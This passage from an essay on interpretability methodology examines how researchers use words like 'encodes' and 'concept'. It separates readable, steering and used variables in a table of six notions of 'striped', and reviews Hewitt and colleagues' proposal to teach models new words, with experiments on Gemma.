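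**Counterfactual** claims concern what would have happened in a particular case. If a model summarised one review as favourable, researchers might ask whether the summary would have been unfavourable had the activation at layer 12 been different. An average effect does not answer this. Suppose steering raises the number of favourable summaries from 50 to 70 out of 100. It may have switched 20 summaries to favourable and changed no others, or switched 35 to favourable and 15 to unfavourable.

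Engineers can rerun a network on the same review with one activation changed, whereas doctors can't give the same patient a different treatment at the same moment. But Joshi and colleagues say that researchers still need a model of what stays fixed when the activation changes. If the change also affects how the network encodes the topic, the rerun doesn't show what a change in sentiment alone would have done.

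The group also ran a pilot study of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. About 53.5% were worded so that a reader could take them as stronger than the method supports. Excluding cases that depended only on conventional phrases lowered this to 47%. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main annotation with human oversight. Seven AI models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the claims separately and agreed only moderately about the strength of the wording (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The study therefore roughly measures how easily readers could misread such papers, not how many findings are wrong.

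The word "encodes" shows how hard it is to fix a term's meaning. In the annotators' instructions, "the model encodes X" counts as a counterfactual claim, but in the same paper's checklist for researchers, "X encodes Y" counts as a claim about association. Taylor and Vickers would presumably advise researchers to drop "encodes" and write, for example, "a probe can read sentiment from layer 12".

### Six notions of "striped"

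The three levels don't distinguish everything that researchers call a concept. For example, a probe's direction and a dictionary element may both rest on evidence of association. The table therefore gives each notion its own name, with examples from a classifier that identifies animals in photographs. The names are illustrative and don't come from a published scheme.

| Notion of "striped" | Test | Claim it licenses | Claim it does not license |
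|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled attribute | Several people label the same pictures independently | People agree about which pictures show stripes | The classifier registers stripes |
| Set of examples | Group pictures with similar activations, then check what they share | This layer treats these pictures alike, and nearly all of them show stripes | The stripes are what make the activations similar |
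| Readable direction | Train a probe on some pictures, test it on new ones and compare it with a probe trained on random labels | A probe can read stripes from this layer | The classifier uses stripes to identify animals |
| Steering direction | Add the direction to the activations for pictures of horses and compare the effect with that of random directions | Adding this direction makes "zebra" a more common answer for these pictures | The classifier normally relies on this direction |
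| Dictionary element | Check new pictures that activate the element strongly, weakly and not at all | In this dictionary, this element responds mostly to stripes | Any other dictionary would have the same element |
| Variable the model uses | Swap this part of the activation between striped and plain animals, and check whether the answers change as predicted on several kinds of picture | On these kinds of picture, the answer depends on this variable in the predicted way | Stripes affect the answer in no other way |

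The labelled attribute corresponds to what Poeta and colleagues call a symbolic concept, and the set of examples corresponds to their clusters. The distinctions between reading a property, steering with a direction and finding a variable that the model uses come from Joshi and colleagues, who also list dictionary elements among the things called features. They report that probes can fit random labels and that automatic descriptions of dictionary elements can score well even on random structure, so two of the tests include comparisons or weak examples.

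Suppose the classifier is like the two-unit network described earlier. One team's probe detects stripes well, but moving activations along its direction hardly changes the classifier's answers. Another team finds a direction that changes most of them. If both teams use the word "concept", one might report that the probe's direction is the classifier's concept of stripes and the other might deny it. If they use separate names, they agree that the layer has a readable direction for stripes and a different steering direction.

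Separate names also let researchers report when the notions coincide. If one direction passed the tests for reading, steering and use, that would be a discovery about the classifier, and it would be harder to state with a single word for all the notions.

Which notion of "concept" researchers need depends on the task. A readable direction is enough to find striped animals in a photo collection. To stop the classifier from calling horses in striped blankets zebras, an engineer would probably need the variable the classifier uses. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering may only require the right group of dimensions, while changing a single stored fact requires picking out individual elements.

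### New words for what models represent

Every row of the table uses the human word "striped", but the classifier's category may differ from ours. It might group zebras with barcodes and miss the faint stripes on a tabby cat. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that researchers should coin new words for such cases. In 2017, OpenAI described a "sentiment neuron" whose activity correlated with the sentiment of texts. Hewitt and colleagues suggest writing "sentiment" with a subscript M, for "machine", as a reminder that the network's version probably differs from ours.

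They also propose a way to teach a language model a new word. They add the word to the model's vocabulary and use it in ordinary prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one. They adjust only the new word's vector, so that the preferred answers become more likely than the rejected ones. The rest of the model stays the same, so it behaves as before when nobody uses the word.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Google's Gemma for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits on the test prompts when the instruction used the word "ensure", but it met them much more often when a trained new word replaced "ensure". In another experiment, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It strongly favoured 5 and 7, so even 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen number. Ten random guesses would give a 69% chance, since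 1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 0.69. A new word for "diverse" made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

Those two words gave the model a human notion. Hewitt and colleagues also tried to learn a notion from the model by training a word for answers that Gemma rates as good, using Gemma's own scores to choose the preferred and rejected answers. Gemma scored the answers 3.8 out of 5 on average when they asked for "extremely" good ones in this sense, and 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not" good ones. A request for an "extremely not" good tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, and refusals were often the answers that Gemma scored lowest.

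The word therefore shifts Gemma's answers in the expected direction, even when combined with "not", which the training did not include. But people still have to work out Gemma's notion of a good answer from the answers themselves. In the table's terms, the new word works like a steering direction applied at the model's input.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that we need new words even though existing ones can describe an unfamiliar notion at length, because a long description is awkward to reuse and to combine with other words. They ask readers to imagine doing without the word "house". They also point out that people can sometimes learn concepts that a machine found first, as four top chess grandmasters did from AlphaZero, a chess-playing system.

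New words would complement the named notions but could not replace them. A new word for the classifier's version of "striped" would distinguish it from the human version, but the word might still refer to a set of pictures, a readable direction or a steering direction. Researchers also could not coin a word for every element in a dictionary of tens of thousands. Hewitt and colleagues want words only for notions general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative.

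### Three policies for the word "concept"

Researchers could **keep "concept" and state its sense** in each paper. This would change current practice least, and people could still find papers by searching for the word. But people who read only the abstract or a news report would not see a definition given in the body of the paper. One sense may also not be enough for a paper. AxBench compared how well methods detect concepts with how well they steer towards them, so describing its results requires at least two senses.

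They could instead drop the word. Nobody could confuse a readable concept with a steering concept, but the literature might split, making it harder for researchers who build probes and those who steer models to find each other's work. Poeta and colleagues, for instance, collected papers for their survey partly by searching for "concept-based" methods. Established names such as "concept bottleneck model" would also have to change.

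Machery's worry about unified theories gives some support to dropping the word "concept", since several groups in interpretability have proposed a single definition. But the search for one has done little obvious harm so far. For example, the attempt to define concepts as sets of data points led to useful results about what sparse autoencoders can separate.

The remaining policy is to **keep "concept" only as a loose heading**. Researchers would use the word in titles, introductions and method names, but name a specific notion whenever they report a result. This policy is the closest to what Taylor and Vickers recommend. Naming the specific notion would be especially important in abstracts, which introduce a subject and report results within a few sentences. In the pilot study by Joshi and colleagues, possible overstatement was about as common in abstracts (53.3% of claims) as in the rest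 of the papers (52.9%).

The policy only requires researchers to name the notion they tested, which need not make papers much longer. For example, "A probe can read stripes from layer 6" is one word longer than "Layer 6 encodes the concept of stripes". The policy doesn't require researchers to state which interventions and alternative explanations a claim covers, which would take more space, or to run every test in the table, which would take far more work.

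Splitting or dropping the term is hardest when writing for people outside the field, because they often need one familiar word. Biologists have a similar problem with "species", which appears in field guides and laws. For a general explanation of how a classifier works, "concept" is probably good enough. But a regulator who wants to know whether a bank's model relies on applicants' nationality needs evidence about a variable the model uses. If the bank reports only that the model "has no concept of nationality", the regulator can't tell whether researchers failed to find a readable direction, failed to steer the model, or showed that nationality makes no difference to its decisions.

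Using "concept" as a loose heading seems the best of the three options, because it keeps most of the word's benefits and removes the word from claims where it can mislead. The evidence for this is indirect, but a survey like Favela and Machery's could test it. The survey would describe the same experiment to some readers as finding a concept and to others as finding a readable direction. If the first group were more likely to expect steering to work too, the choice of words would matter in practice.
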